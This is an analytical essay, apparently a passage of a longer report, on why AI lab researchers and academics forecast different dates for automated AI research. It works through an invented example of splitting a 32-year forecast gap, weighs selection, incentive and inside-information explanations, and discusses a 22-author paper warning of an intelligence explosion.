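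### How to divide a gap of 32 years

If labs forecast 2028 for event A, such as a superhuman AI researcher, and academics forecast 2060 for event B, such as AI that can do every job, their forecasts are 32 years apart. Both groups would have to answer both questions to show how much of that gap comes from the definitions. Here are some invented answers.

| | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| Labs | **2028** | 2032 |
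| Academics | 2045 | **2060** |

One way to divide the gap is to change the question for the academics. Asked about A instead of B, they would say 2045, which is 15 years earlier. The other 17 years are a disagreement about A:

$$32 = (2060 - 2045) + (2045 - 2028) = 15 + 17$$

It is equally legitimate to change the question for the labs. Asked about B instead of A, they would say 2032, which is only 4 years later. The other 28 years are a disagreement about B:

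$$32 = (2032 - 2028) + (2060 - 2032) = 4 + 28$$

Definitions therefore explain 47% of the gap if we use the academics' estimate in this example, that 15 years separate the two events, or about 13% if we use the labs' estimate of 4 years. Both answers are valid. The two estimates differ because the groups disagree about AI, probably about whether automated research would speed up everything else. Using the average of 9.5 years would hide that disagreement.

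Real forecasts hint at a similar pattern. The AI Futures Project thinks AI that beats top experts at everything could arrive within about a year of the superhuman AI researcher. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect a gap of twenty years between AI that can handle day-long software tasks and AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. These are different pairs of events, and neither group consists of lab staff. But if lab staff think like the AI Futures Project, changing the event will hardly move their dates, and a study that varied the question only for them would find that definitions barely matter. The same study of outsiders could find a large effect, as the random assignment of wordings among conference authors already suggests.

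### What could explain the rest?

Some of the remaining gap could arise before anyone starts work at a lab. Participants in the interviews mentioned that "deep believers" often leave academia to join one. This wouldn't have to be a strong tendency to have a large effect. Suppose that 30% of all researchers expect automated AI research by 2030 and that these people are three times as likely as the others to join a lab. The share of believers among lab staff would be

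$$\frac{0.3 \times 3}{0.3 \times 3 + 0.7} \approx 56\%$$

If people who expect automation soon are more likely to join labs, a majority of lab staff could expect it by 2030 without anyone having changed their mind or learned anything new. The evidence for this selection is mostly what participants said about other people. A survey could test it by asking doctoral students when they expect automation, once before they choose a job and again two years later.

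Money is the most obvious incentive. Labs answer to investors, and a company that may soon automate its own research sounds more valuable than one that sells a useful coding tool. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in late October 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #192*), so its optimism now more directly affects what people will pay for its shares.

There is decent evidence that lab staff mean what they say. The interviews were anonymous, so the lab scientists had much less reason to promote their employers, and they still mostly saw a clear path. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many senior people tone this down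 for the press. His account carries some weight because he was attacking both companies, although he was also campaigning for his own view. Lab staff could still be sincere and wrong, and it is easier to believe in a future that would make one's employer valuable.

The professor who saw no obstacles said that academic culture rewards criticism, and that people may take a lack of it as ignorance. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion risked "being a bit of a crackpot" in the eyes of colleagues. Lab staff, by contrast, said that their leaders bring up the subject themselves and encourage discussion. Academics might therefore give later dates in public than in private, while lab staff might feel awkward about giving a late one.

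These pressures may depend more on where people work than on what type of employer they have. A professor in China told the interviewers that Chinese AI companies concentrate on applications and making money, and that people there think an intelligence explosion is years away. Chinese companies also have to please investors, so a profit motive alone doesn't seem to lead people to predict early dates. This is only second-hand testimony from 2025, but it suggests that "Silicon Valley" might describe one side of the divide more accurately than "the labs".

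Another possible explanation, more favorable to lab staff, is that they have private information, while outsiders depend on what CSET calls "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Lab staff also have better access to models. One former lab scientist in the interviews thought their main advantage was having seen earlier objections to rapid progress turn out to be false.

The AI Futures Project's November revision comes closest to testing this explanation. Its forecasters already expected rapid progress, yet they moved their dates forward considerably when METR published some of what it had learned inside Anthropic. That suggests inside information matters. But Mowshowitz thinks people should have made much of this change months earlier, based on what the labs had already said. Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first, then became less comfortable with them over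 the following weeks without getting any inside information himself. He notes that Google DeepMind has caught up on public benchmarks, although its data on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's picture of Anthropic. He argues that catching up should have been hard if AI were already the main source of a lab's speed.

People can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Toner and colleagues describe some observers who see today's use of AI in research as the start of a feedback loop, and others who compare it to the switch from paper to spreadsheets. People who disagree about whether further progress needs a missing idea would also interpret the evidence differently. Disclosure would not resolve this kind of disagreement quickly, because both sides expect much the same results for the next few months.

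These explanations also reinforce one another. A student who believes in rapid progress joins a lab, sees impressive internal results, receives shares and spends every day with colleagues who agree. Even that person may not know which of these mattered most. The four former lab scientists in the interviews might have helped to separate the causes, because they had worked in a lab but no longer did. Their views were mixed, but this is weak evidence because people leave labs for many reasons. Coxon, for example, left because he thought the technology was coming too fast.

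### Academics and lab scientists on one paper

Some academics and frontier-lab researchers agree that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. They give this warning in a paper published with the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include the prominent academics Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, as well as OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's Clark. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* gives the paper's summary and lists many of its authors.

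Some of the authors are hard to classify. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that Dawn Song is both a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Meta's vice president of AI research. Eric Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer, but Microsoft wasn't among the five frontier companies in Field and colleagues' study. Hinton used to work at Google. All of them wrote in a personal capacity. A survey that recorded only their main employer would miss most of this.

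The paper also makes more cautious claims than its publicity does. It reports tentative extrapolations that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, and it attributes the expectation of full automation within a few years to "some experts". Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, adds that the authors consider an intelligence explosion far from certain. Limited compute, long training runs, diminishing returns or tasks that resist automation could all prevent one.

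Sina's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026) describes how the paper calculates that AI could compress a year's worth of today's progress into about five weeks. The paper cites estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates when returns are above 1. If AI fully automated the research, returns stayed in that range and no new bottleneck appeared, progress could reach that speed, ten times today's, within about a year and a half. Davidson's example of a correction for growing compute lowers such estimates by a quarter, which would put the bottom of the range below 1 but leave the top at about 1.4.

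All of this is conditional on full automation, and academics had been open to such conditional claims for some time. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*, 53% of respondents to the 2023 survey of conference authors gave at least even odds to a similar feedback loop, in which AI does most research and development and technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast in under five years. The institute campaigns on the risks of AI, but the survey's sample leaned towards academics. Many respondents who gave late dates for automation evidently thought its effects could be enormous.

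The Cambridge paper therefore counts against the idea that academics as a group dismiss the labs' concerns. It is much weaker evidence that the two groups expect the same dates. Its authors chose to take part, and Hinton and Bengio have warned about AI for years, so they don't represent the typical professor. People with very different forecasts could also agree to the wording. Clark could sign it with a 60% chance of full automation by the end of 2028 in mind, alongside a co-author who thought a 5% chance was enough to justify preparing. If each of the 22 had also given a year for the superhuman AI researcher, readers could have seen whether the professors' answers were later than the lab scientists'.
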